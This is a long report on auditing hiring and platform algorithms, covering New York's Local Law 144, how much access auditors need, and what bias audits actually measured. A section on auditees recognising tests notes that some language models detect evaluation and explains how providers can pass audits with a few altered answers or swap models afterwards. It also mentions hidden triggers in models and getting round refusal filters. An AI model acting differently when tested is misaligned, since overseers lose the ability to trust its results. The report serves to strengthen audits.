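Suppose an employer bases 40% of its hiring decision on a tool's score, 30% on an interview and 30% on experience. The law covers the tool. If the employer changes the weights to 30% for the score and 40% for the interview, the same software no longer needs an audit, although it still affects who gets the job. Whether the law applies depends on how the employer makes its decisions, which can't be determined by examining the software, so one employer may need an audit while another using the same tool does not.

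The rule also covers a model only if a computer chooses, at least in part, the inputs and their relative importance. A formula with weights set entirely by hand is therefore exempt, even if someone set them in order to discriminate. Groves and colleagues read this as limiting the law to deep learning, the technique behind large neural networks. The rule's wording seems broader, since it would also fit simpler statistical models if a computer selects the inputs and calculates the weights.

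Audits under New York's law must compare applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. They need not examine age, disability or religion. Other laws still forbid discrimination on these grounds, but a company can pass its yearly audit without anyone checking for it. This is a serious omission. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, the first American settlement over bias in algorithmic hiring concerned age. The company, iTutorGroup, agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 in a case about software that automatically screened out older applicants.

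One practical argument for the city's choice is that employers already know the definitions, because the rule takes its categories from a form on which they report the sex and race of their staff to the federal government. Many employers know much less about applicants' disabilities or religion, and applicants may have good reasons not to disclose them. The argument for leaving out age is weaker, because employers can often estimate it from dates on a résumé.

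The law's definition seems to have stayed the same through 2026. The department's page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, links to the 2021 law and its rule and lists no amendment. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees and uses the 2021 definition unchanged.

The agency has changed more. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told clients in November that the agency had more money and staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner who favours vigorous enforcement. It advised companies to list their automated hiring tools, pricing models and customer-service chatbots.

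### How the definition took shape

The council passed the law in late 2021 and left the detailed rules to the department, which published two drafts, held a hearing on each and adopted the final version in April 2023. Groves and colleagues analysed the 46 comments submitted in the last round to learn what people had wanted from the rules. Seven came from companies that develop these systems, three from employment platforms, six from employment law firms, four from audit firms and 13 from civil society organisations. Labour unions and other workers' groups were poorly represented.

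The main dispute was over scope. Vendors and platforms argued that the law was too broad and burdensome, and one platform wanted an internal team to replace the independent auditor. Civil society groups often asked the department to remove the "substantially assist" condition, predicting that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt, effectively nullifying the law. Industry commenters wanted to keep the condition, and it stayed. One local coalition opposed the law altogether because it covered hiring but not other uses of algorithms at work, such as assigning tasks or disciplining staff.

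Groves and colleagues also interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Groves and colleagues conclude that lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt.

According to the documents, the 2021 law already included the language about tools that "substantially assist" decisions, and the department's rule gave those words their restrictive three-part meaning. This differs slightly from the paper's account, which attributes much of the law's failure to the last-minute addition of that language. Industry didn't win every argument about scope, because the final version of the rule expanded the definition of machine learning and related techniques.

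Most of the auditors supported the law's aims but thought it did not work well. One said that the definition "creates huge loopholes", and another called it "too open for interpretation". For many, the first difficulty was a client asking whether an audit was worth paying for. Auditors had to start with how the client weighed the tool's scores rather than with the tool's effects. Some interviewees were more forgiving, and one compared the law to the first pancake in a batch, which always comes out badly but makes the later ones better.

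Auditors also had to decide questions of scope that the rules left open. One told the researchers that the guidance includes almost nothing on how to sample a client's data, and that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". None of those interviewed admitted to doing so.

This evidence comes mostly from auditors, who would get more work if the law covered more tools and so have a reason to dislike a narrow definition. Some of the researchers had submitted comments on the rule, and not every known auditor agreed to take part. Still, the auditors' complaint about the definition follows directly from the text of the rule, and they had seen clients struggle with it.

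### What 391 employers published

*Null Compliance* recruited 155 Cornell University students to check how many employers were complying. The study drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up mainly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, each student searched employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for audit reports and notices to applicants, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices sent only to applicants.

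After the researchers had checked the students' findings and written to the employers, the total came to 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

| Employers | Number checked | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With New York City jobs open at the time | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without New York City jobs open | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

It would be easy to conclude that 95% of the employers had broken the law, but the study doesn't support this. An employer might have had no audit report on its website for any of several reasons:

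- It didn't use a hiring tool.
- It used one but had never heard of the law.
- It had decided that its tool fell outside the definition.
- It was still looking for an auditor.
- It had commissioned an audit and decided not to publish it.
- It had published the report somewhere the students didn't find.

Some of these employers would have been breaking the law and others would not, but an outsider can't tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". They can count the employers that have published an audit, but they can't calculate a compliance rate because they don't know how many employers the law covers. The term describes what the public can know about an employer, not a milder form of non-compliance.

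Employers' replies show how much the law's reach depends on their own interpretation. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply. Another employer published a bias audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law didn't cover its tool. The law gives applicants no formal way to challenge an employer's interpretation. In the early months the city relied on complaints to find violations, and the New York State Comptroller later reviewed how well this worked.

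The students' sample can't show how common audits were across the city. Employers that recruit at Cornell tend to offer professional jobs, and companies that hire warehouse or restaurant staff may use different tools. The original list also included employers that the researchers already knew had published audits, so the 5% figure may overstate the rate among similar employers. The search took place within five months of the start of enforcement, when some employers may still have been preparing. None of this affects the argument about null compliance, which is based on the design of the law and would also apply to a larger sample.

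The published reports also left out 20% of the impact ratios because the groups concerned each made up less than 2% of the data. Most of the omitted ratios were for indigenous people. Nearly all the ratios that employers did publish were above 0.8, which raises separate questions about measurement.

*Null Compliance* proposes basing coverage on a system's purpose. Any system that turns information about applicants into a simple score or ranking would need an audit, regardless of how the employer used it or which technique the developer chose. Employers would have far less room to exempt themselves, and applicants assessed by the same tool at different companies would have the same protection.

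Such a change would have drawbacks. The researchers acknowledge that the existing test may encourage employers to rely less on automated scores, and a law based on purpose would remove that incentive. It could also require an audit of a simple scoring sheet that recruiters barely look at. A smaller reform would require any employer that uses a scoring tool and claims an exemption to publish that claim and its reasons. This wouldn't add any audits, but it would let outsiders distinguish an employer that doesn't use a tool from one that considers its tool exempt.

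### Facts and politics

Some auditors think an audit should only answer a factual question. Two people interviewed by Groves and colleagues said an auditor should give "a review, a score, or a grade" but no advice. Bogen reports a comparison between narrow audits and hypothesis testing in science, where researchers run a controlled test for a particular effect and work out whether chance could explain the result.

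The case for this view rests on legitimacy as well as accuracy. An elected council can decide that employers must check their hiring tools for differences by race and sex. An auditor who then adds or drops questions replaces the council's priorities with their own, and a paying client will want some questions dropped. A fixed question limits the influence of both the auditor and the client. It also makes the result harder to dismiss, because critics who distrust the auditor can recalculate it.

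Others argue that the most important decisions come before the auditor starts measuring, and that those decisions are political. Bogen describes lists of harms as places where political negotiation happens. She also cites researchers who warn that defining an analysis too tightly reinforces a narrow idea of which risks matter.

New York's experience supports this argument. Companies and campaigners fought over the words "substantially assist" because the outcome would decide how many tools auditors examined. The council could not have used measurement to decide whether to include age, whether 17 women should have their own ratio, or how much weight makes a score decisive. Companies also work to improve an official metric and may neglect whatever it leaves out.

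People who see audits as factual can accept all this and reply that legislators should settle the political questions before the audit begins. This is a good answer for some of New York's choices, because the council and the department chose the groups and the measure in public, after hearings, and voters who dislike the result know whom to blame. It doesn't work well for coverage, since each employer decides privately whether the law applies to its own tool. The auditor's choice of data is almost as hard for outsiders to see.

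Bogen recommends that assessors disclose their methods and assumptions and tell readers about relevant effects their assessment did not cover. A New York auditor who followed this advice would still report ratios only for sex and race, but would also state that the audit had not checked for discrimination by age or disability. A 60-year-old applicant could then see that a good ratio was not evidence that the tool treated older people fairly.

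## How much access does an assessor need?

Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system in the Indian state of Telangana, but could not get access to it. The system performs "entity resolution", which means matching records in separate databases that seem to belong to the same person. A wrong match could attribute someone else's car to a person applying for welfare. To measure how often matches are wrong, an auditor would have to check a sample of them against the truth. Without access, Amnesty published its methodology and human rights findings in 2024 instead of a completed audit.

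Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who recount the case, consider it significant that even a well-resourced international organisation could not finish the work. They also describe two audits in Argentina that got further. In the first, a laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires worked from the published methodology of a system that predicts teenage pregnancies in Salta, and found bias in the system's database and contamination in its training data. In the second, civil society groups in Buenos Aires brought a constitutional challenge against a facial recognition system that could legally search only for fugitives. The court ordered technical examinations, which showed that the system's users had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list. Testing the software from outside would not have revealed this, because the problem was whom users searched for, not how well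 the software matched faces.

### Six ways to gather evidence

Online platforms are easier for outsiders to test than government databases, because anyone can open an account. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) describes six methods a regulator could use on social media. Academics and civil society groups pioneered these methods, often without the platforms' help.

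| Method | What the auditor does | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the source code, or a plain-English description of it | What the developers intended and which goal the system optimises | What users see as a result; the code may be too large for any one engineer to understand |
| User survey | Questions users about their experience | A rough picture of problems that deserve investigation | What caused the problems; people also misremember, or feel pressure to give a certain answer |
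| Scraping audit | Runs a program that collects what web pages display | How common some content is, and how results differ between search terms | Anything the pages don't display; a small change of layout can also break the program |
| API audit | Sends requests through a programmatic interface (API) that the platform provides | Similar facts, with less effort | Anything the platform left out of the interface |
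| Sock-puppet audit | Programs simulated users and records what the platform shows them | What a person with a given profile may see | What real users see |
| Crowd-sourced audit | Collects data from real users, for instance through a browser extension | What the volunteers saw, and how it differed between them | What people who didn't volunteer saw; by 2021 auditors had shown it to work only on desktop computers |

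A regulator might want to know whether a video platform recommends self-harm videos to 13-year-olds. Simulated accounts could show that the platform will do so for a child who lingers on sad videos, but not how many children this happens to, because the auditor invented the accounts' viewing habits. Data from volunteers would give a better estimate, although the families who volunteer may be unusual. The code could reveal whether the system optimises for viewing time, which would help explain the pattern and suggest a remedy.

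Personalisation is the main reason for collecting data from real users. Bodo, Helberger and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* that each person's feed is unique and private, so nobody can tell from their own feed what other people see. They built a browser plug-in called Robin to record what consenting users saw. This created a privacy problem because the plug-in monitored the users as well as the platform. The project's safeguards included an informed-consent process and a form for justifying which websites the plug-in could monitor.

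A regulator can use legal powers to overcome some of the limits in the table, for instance by ordering a platform to build a custom interface. The Ada Lovelace Institute still warns against relying on technical tests alone. It wants regulators to also read a company's policies and interview its staff, so that they can compare the company's stated practices with what its systems do.

### The case against black-box audits

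The most influential argument for deeper access comes from Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They distinguish four main levels:

- **Black-box access:** the auditor can send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more.
- **Grey-box access:** the auditor also sees some internal information, such as the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next words.
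- **White-box access:** the auditor can inspect and modify the whole model, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training.
- **Outside-the-box access:** the auditor sees how the developer built, tested and deployed the system, through its code, training data, documents and internal test results.

An auditor with black-box access to a hiring tool could submit invented résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. White-box access would let them look inside the model for the features that drive its scores. With outside-the-box access, they might learn that the developer trained the model on the past decisions of a company that rarely hired women. The last two levels are independent, since an auditor may have a model's weights but know nothing about its training data.

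Casper and colleagues argue first that a modern AI system accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all. An auditor who can only send queries has to guess which inputs matter, and is likely to miss rare failures, such as a hidden trigger that changes the system's behaviour. White-box access makes the search more efficient because the auditor can calculate how a small change to the input would alter the output, then move step by step towards a failure.

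An auditor with black-box access also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the model may be unable to, or a filter may be blocking its answer. The difference matters because someone may find a way around the filter. An auditor with white-box access can study the model without the filter, or train it a little further to see whether a hidden ability appears. Documents also help by showing what the developer already knew about the system's faults and what it did about them.

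Casper and colleagues make a strong argument about which techniques each level of access makes possible, but they offer weaker evidence of how much difference those techniques make in practice, because they drew on existing research and didn't test whether comparable auditors find more faults when given more access. Most of their examples concern large neural networks, so the benefit of more access may be smaller for a simple hiring model. Three of the researchers worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from better access.

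### When testing from outside is enough

Companies object that deeper access would expose trade secrets, and some have argued that it isn't needed. While lobbying the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that testing inputs and outputs would always be a better way to verify a system's performance than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

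Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, in *Auditing AI* (an online essay, not the MIT Press book), make a more careful case for limited access. To find the minimum access an auditor needs, they consider the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model and the finished model in turn. An auditor can't determine how the finished system behaves from the first three, because developers could produce both a discriminatory and a non-discriminatory model from the same data. Testing that behaviour directly requires access to the finished model. They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car, which can reveal a lot about its safety without inspecting every component.

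They conclude that black-box access to the finished model is often more than enough. Describing the training procedure would give away the most intellectual property, so an auditor should ask for those details sparingly. Even black-box access carries some risk, because anyone with unlimited queries could in theory reconstruct the model, and they suggest that a cap on queries might be appropriate. They also accept that an auditor may need more than the finished model when a person wants to contest a decision and trace the choices that led to it.

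Outside testing has found serious faults. Buolamwini and Gebru's study of face analysis, for example, needed only photographs and the systems' outputs. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite three later audits that adapted this approach to India, two of commercial face-analysis services and one of speech recognition. In all three, systems that performed well on Western benchmarks did worse on Indian faces or voices.

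However, these audits set out to find a fault, and one good example can prove that one exists. Certifying that a system has no such fault is much harder. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) note in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that an auditor would have to test every possible input to prove the absence of misconduct. Black-box access can therefore be enough for a newspaper investigating a platform but too little for a regulator that wants to declare the same platform safe.

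To address the concern about secrecy, Casper and colleagues suggest "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any analysis on a model but can't copy its weights. The developer could provide this through a specially designed interface, or the auditor could work in a secure room on the developer's premises. Confidentiality rules from other audited industries could add legal protection. These arrangements cost more than ordinary queries and require auditors with technical skills, so a regulator may reasonably reserve them for systems that could do great harm.

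### Proving that a fairer model exists

Some questions require far less access than they seem to. In the United States, a job applicant's claim that an employer's AI model has a discriminatory effect may involve three steps. The applicant first shows that the model produces different outcomes for different groups. The employer can then reply that the model serves a legitimate business need. To win, the applicant must prove that the employer could have met this need with a less discriminatory alternative, without undue hardship.

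The obvious way to prove that a fairer model would work as well is to train one, but few applicants have the data or computing power. Employers and developers also tend to treat their models and data as trade secrets, and judges have been reluctant to make them share. Even when a company cooperates, searching for a fairer model can be difficult, as the dispute between Upstart and its independent monitor showed.

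Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose a way to show that a fairer model exists without building it. Each model has a loss, which measures its errors, and a fairness gap, which is the difference between the rates at which it selects two groups. Plotting the lowest loss that any model can achieve at each fairness gap gives a curve called the Pareto frontier. If an employer's model lies well away from this frontier, the employer could have used an equally accurate but less discriminatory model.

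Finding the frontier for large models normally means training many of them. Cen and colleagues avoided this by deriving a formula that puts an upper limit on the loss L of the best model with a fairness gap of Δ. Leaving out an error term, it has the form:

L(Δ) ≤ B(N, D) + g(Δ)

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training examples. The function g depends on the population of applicants but not on the size of the model. Only B changes with size, and earlier research suggests that it shrinks in proportion to 1/N^α + 1/D^β, where α and β are constants. The applicant's experts can therefore train small models, use them to estimate the constants, and calculate where the frontier would lie for a model as large as the employer's.

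Cen and colleagues found that as few as seven small models can be enough. The experts would need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the size of the employer's model and the amount of data used to train it. They would not need the model itself.

This result is promising, but the evidence for it is still mostly theoretical. The formula covers only one measure of accuracy and one of fairness, and it assumes that applicants' data follow a particular statistical pattern. In experiments on synthetic data, the formula still worked when some of its assumptions failed. The researchers did not test it on a real hiring model, and they can't say whether courts would accept the calculation as proof. They suggest it could at least help an applicant persuade a judge to order more disclosure.

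### When the auditee can recognise the test

An audit based on queries is only useful if the auditor gets the same answers as everyone else. A company may be able to identify an auditor's queries, for example because the regulator announced the audit. It could then give the auditor fairer answers without changing how it treats ordinary users. Some language models can also detect that they are being tested, even if their developer doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

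*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes an apparent case of this from a 2025 Reuters report. Japanese regulators were looking for scam advertisements in Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements on its platforms. According to Reuters, Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the scam advertisements that appeared. The regulators would have seen fewer scams, although Meta hadn't introduced a systematic filter for them.

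A company may have to change very few answers to pass. Suppose a hiring tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a gap of 0.10, and the auditor allows a gap of up to 0.05. Godinot and colleagues show that the smallest number of answers the company must change is at least:

m = (true gap − allowed gap) × size of the smaller group

In this example, m = (0.10 − 0.05) × 100 = 5. The company could turn a failure into a pass by changing five of its 200 answers.

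An auditor can try to catch this by including some people for whom they already know the tool's real answer, perhaps because they submitted the same application as an ordinary user. If the company can't recognise these people, the chance of catching at least one false answer is:

P = 1 − (1 − m/n)^k

Here n is the total number of answers and k is the number the auditor can check. With 20 known answers, the auditor has a 40% chance of catching the company in the example. With 100, the chance rises to 92%, but collecting that many real answers may be expensive or impossible.

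In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) studied auditors who compare a company's answers with independent data about what the right answers should be. They proved that public data can't expose a company that manipulates its answers, because the company can consult the same data and choose answers that look both fair and plausible. Private data can sometimes expose the manipulation, but because the auditor must allow for honest errors, the company can pass off some manipulated answers as mistakes.

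Their experiments used census data on employment and photographs of celebrities. A company could typically hide a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups before the auditor would have become suspicious. The researchers then gave the auditor samples of 100 to 5,000 examples. When the task was to tell whether a celebrity was smiling, the amount a company could hide fell towards zero, because models normally make few mistakes on this task and false answers stand out. In the other three cases, some unfairness remained undetectable even with the larger samples.

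A newer approach keeps the company from learning which answers the auditor will use. In the 2026 protocol by Godinot and colleagues, the company must answer for many more people than the auditor will use, and the auditor retrieves a subset through private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for fetching database entries without revealing which ones. In the hiring example, the auditor might ask about 2,000 people and use only 200 of the answers. To remove the same gap from all 2,000, the company would have to change 50 answers instead of 5. Godinot and colleagues prove that hiding unfairness takes substantially more false answers under their protocol, which makes detection more likely. The company doesn't have to change its model, but the auditor needs the power to impose the protocol.

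Even if a company answers honestly during an audit, it could later replace its model with one that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions and different answers to everyone else. In 2024 Godinot and colleagues proved that, if a model is flexible enough to fit any data, no method of choosing questions protects against this better than picking them at random. They argue that regulators should therefore have more than black-box access.

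Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much unfairness such a switch could add. In the worst case, the gap between the groups can grow by at least:

(N − B) / s

In this formula, N is the number of people whose results the company could change to widen the gap, B is the number of people the auditor checks, and s is the size of the larger group. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women. The company could widen the gap by selecting any of the 500 rejected men or rejecting any of the 400 selected women, so N is 900. If the auditor checks 200 people, the gap could grow by (900 − 200)/1,000 = 0.70, from 0.10 to 0.80. Checking 400 people would reduce the possible increase to 0.50.

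A company that did this would select most men and very few women, and its own staff would probably notice. The formula also assumes unlimited computing power and a model that can take any form. In Verma and colleagues' experiments with ordinary models, the possible increase was smaller than the theoretical figure, and larger audits still reduced it without eliminating it.

These results show what a determined cheat could do, but not how often companies cheat. They still give auditors good reasons to keep their reference data private, avoid announcing individual queries, and compare a company's official answers with those ordinary users receive.

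A company could use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to prove facts about a model while keeping the model secret. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 system that uses such proofs to certify a model's fairness on the data it receives during deployment, which would make it harder for a company to behave well only for the audit. These proofs need the company's cooperation and may take a lot of computing power. Secure hardware is another option, but the auditor then has to trust its manufacturer. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that auditors can also pool their queries, though researchers have only begun to consider what happens if some auditors are untrustworthy.

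### Legal barriers to outside testing

Researchers who audit a system without the company's permission may face legal risks. Platforms' terms of service often prohibit scraping and the fake accounts used in sock-puppet audits. A company could close a researcher's account or threaten to sue, even if the research is in the public interest.

Experts at an October 2024 workshop, which Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy organised with Stanford, MIT and the non-profit Humane Intelligence, called for legal "safe harbors" to protect outside evaluators of general-purpose AI. People who look for flaws in ordinary software have some legal protections and established ways to report what they find, and they are sometimes paid for it. Evaluators of AI models have much less of this support. Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, said it wasn't clear whom to tell about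 a flaw in a model that many other companies have built into their products.

Companies have also withdrawn access they once offered voluntarily. Boutopoulou (2026) notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter, now X, ended free API access for academic researchers in 2023. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers widely used to study its platforms. Voluntary access is a weak basis for holding a company to account if the company can end it at any time.

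The European Union has tried to solve this by giving researchers a legal right to data. Article 40 of the DSA lets them obtain data from the largest platforms and search engines to study what the law calls systemic risks, such as harm to children or elections. The Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán's guide, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, adds that researchers may also use the data to assess what platforms do about these risks. The law covers services that reach about 10% of the EU's population each month. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that the European Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to the services covered in August 2026, and that the Commission can fine a service up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the law.

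Researchers can ask a platform for public data, such as posts that anyone can read, under Article 40(12). They can apply to a national regulator under Article 40(4) for data that isn't public, which might include the results of a platform's internal experiments. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, decides most of these applications because many of the platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland.

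The second route has demanding conditions. Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS listed them in a September talk, summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Applicants must work at an academic institution and have no commercial interests in the research, so the journalists who tested TikTok with automated accounts would not qualify. Applicants also need a data management plan, a data protection assessment and strong security, and must show that they can't get the data elsewhere. A study that compares several platforms requires a separate application for each.

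By 16 September 2026, regulators had not approved any requests for non-public data, so more than three years after the DSA began to apply to the largest platforms, there was still no study based on this kind of access. Requests could still succeed, because many were under review and regulators were going through several rounds of questions with researchers. Platforms varied widely in how they handled requests for public data. Bruns reports that companies disagreed about which data counts as public, used very different application forms and sometimes responded slowly.

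Researchers who do obtain data still have to check it. Scientists who received data from Meta through an earlier programme, Social Science One, later discovered errors that undermined some of their published work. During a separate study of political polarisation on Facebook in 2020, the platform's algorithm changed without notice. Researchers who receive data under Article 40 could look for similar problems by comparing it with records volunteers have collected from their own accounts.

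## Do the measurements show what they are taken to show?

An auditor with full access to a system still has to decide what to measure. People usually want an audit to assess something nobody can observe directly, such as whether a hiring tool is fair or how much danger a child is in. The auditor can only count things like interviews, arrests or hospital bills, and has to assume that they reflect what people care about. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure.

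*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this idea from the social sciences to the study of algorithms. One of its examples is software that American healthcare providers use to choose patients for extra support. The providers want to find the patients with the greatest needs, but many of the models predict who will cost the most. Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with similar needs because they had less access to care, so even a model that predicted costs perfectly could overlook Black patients who needed support. In one model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

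A measurement can also be unreliable, meaning that it gives different results when nothing has changed. In an example from Jacobs and Wallach, a model used students' test results to score a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience. He received 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) links reliability to random errors and validity to systematic ones. An auditor can reduce random errors by averaging repeated measurements. This doesn't help with systematic errors, because a scale that reads two kilograms too high will do so every time.

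The impact ratio has a validity problem as a measure of fairness. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, half of each group are qualified, and a tool selects 50 men and 50 women. The ratio is a perfect 1. But the tool might have selected 45 of the 50 qualified men and only 25 of the 50 qualified women, filling the remaining places with unqualified people. A qualified woman would then be five times as likely as a qualified man to be rejected.

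*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) explains why New York City's Local Law 144 might still rely on this ratio. An auditor can calculate it for a tool in daily use without knowing who was qualified, and employers rarely know this about people they rejected. The federal guidelines behind the four-fifths rule also qualify it more than many people who cite it do. A ratio above 0.8 doesn't clear an employer because, according to the text reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), a smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms".

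### What 116 bias audits measured

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of audits under the New York law. The city keeps no public collection, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching websites for every bias audit published between July 2023, when enforcement began, and early November 2024. They found 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations and covering 116 audits, with each audit giving the results for one tool and one type of job. They probably missed some. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination in hiring, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

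In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the finding in *Null Compliance* that 96% of published ratios were above that line, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined, and none from comparing men with women. When Gerchick and colleagues treated each type of comparison as a separate set of results, 23% of the sets contained a low ratio. In 41% of those sets, a tool had selected a non-white group at less than four-fifths of the rate for white applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern, and some of the low ratios may reflect chance in small groups.

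The researchers also found that auditors disagreed about how to calculate the ratio. It should never exceed 1, because the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate. Yet 54% of the audits included a ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which group to use for comparison. Two auditors with the same counts could therefore report different ratios. In one case, the auditor seems to have ignored groups that made up less than 2% of applicants when choosing the comparison group, and then reported a ratio for a small group whose rate was higher than the comparison group's.

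The choice of data caused more serious problems. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, which come from real use of a tool, and 16% used test data. The researchers couldn't tell which kind the remaining 9% used. The law allows test data when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, but it doesn't specify what the test data should look like. Some auditors produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. If every group's scores come from the same random process, the ratios will tend towards 1 whatever the real tool does. Other test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

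In *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, Hasan, Brown and colleagues draw on four years of assessing systems for clients to describe what good test data require. The data should imitate the conditions under which people use the tool, record people's self-reported race and sex, and include enough people from each group of concern. To measure errors, the auditor also needs an independent judgement of which applicants were good, which the paper calls "no trivial matter". Small vendors often can't get real résumés with this information. Hasan and colleagues suggest that auditors then identify a specific way the tool might fail and create data to test for it. Even invented résumés that differ only in the applicant's name would test the actual tool, which random scores can't do.

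The law lets auditors pool historical data from several employers, and readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that had published the report. Gerchick and colleagues noticed identical results in reports from different employers, which they call "silent duplicates". Reports on HireVue's tools, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, probably included results from the same underlying analyses. The researchers couldn't establish why, and legal pooling may be the explanation. But someone applying to JetBlue can't know whether the published figures describe how JetBlue treats its applicants.

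Comparing reports over time was also difficult. The researchers could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 with a report from 2024. Some of the newer reports seemed to use data from the same period as the old ones, so comparing the two could not show whether anything had changed.

### Applicants who don't state their race or sex

Many applicants leave questions about race and sex blank. Auditors reported that this information was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and in several it was missing for far more people than had provided it. Auditors leave these people out of the ratios, which can distort the results if they differ from everyone else, and an auditor can't assume that they don't.

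In the hiring example from earlier sections, the tool selected 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Suppose 40 more people applied without stating their sex, and the tool selected 20 of them. Even if half of the 40 are men and half are women, the overall selection rates for men and women could still vary widely, depending on how many of the 20 selected were men.

| Applicants of unstated sex | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
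|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the audit | 50/100 = 0.50 | 40/100 = 0.40 | Women: 0.40/0.50 = 0.80 |
| The 20 selected are men and the 20 rejected are women | 70/120 = 0.58 | 40/120 = 0.33 | Women: 0.33/0.58 = 0.57 |
| The 20 selected are women and the 20 rejected are men | 50/120 = 0.42 | 60/120 = 0.50 | Men: 0.42/0.50 = 0.83 |

The published ratio of 0.80 is therefore consistent with severe discrimination against women and with a tool that favours them.

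Gerchick and colleagues used a simpler method to find the possible range for each ratio in the real audits. They assumed that all the applicants with missing data belonged to one group and left the other groups' rates unchanged. If a group has *a* known applicants, *s* of whom the tool selected, and *x* applicants have missing data, the group's true selection rate lies between:

s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

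The selection rate is lowest if the tool rejected everyone with missing data and highest if it selected them all. For a group of 17 people, seven of them selected, adding ten people with missing data would give a range from 26% (7/27) to 63% (17/27).

Using this method, the researchers found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. The data can't rule this out, but the figure doesn't estimate how many tools discriminate. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%. Both figures presumably include ratios that were below 0.8 as published. The result depends heavily on an assumption about the missing applicants that the auditors couldn't test.

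Auditors in New York can't fill these gaps by guessing an applicant's race or sex from, say, a name. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules forbid inferred data in a bias audit, even if the tool itself infers these characteristics. Wariness of such guesses is reasonable because they introduce errors of their own. Gerchick and colleagues propose that auditors publish the selection rate for people who didn't state their race or sex, along with the range of possible ratios. An auditor who already has to report the number of these people could do this with little extra work.

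Some auditors and companies made their results sound more certain than they were. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" various standards even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor reported a failure.

### The median and the real cut-off

For tools that score applicants, New York's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers interview half of their applicants. As an earlier example showed, a tool that passes at the median can fail at the cut-off an employer uses.

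In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) show how two groups can be equal at the median and very unequal elsewhere. Suppose men's and women's scores both follow a bell curve with an average of 50, but the standard deviation is 14 for men and 6 for women. A cut-off of 64 selects about 16% of the men and 1% of the women, while a cut-off of 36 selects about 84% of the men and 99% of the women. The tool therefore favours men at a selective employer and women at an unselective one, although the official ratio is 1 in both cases.

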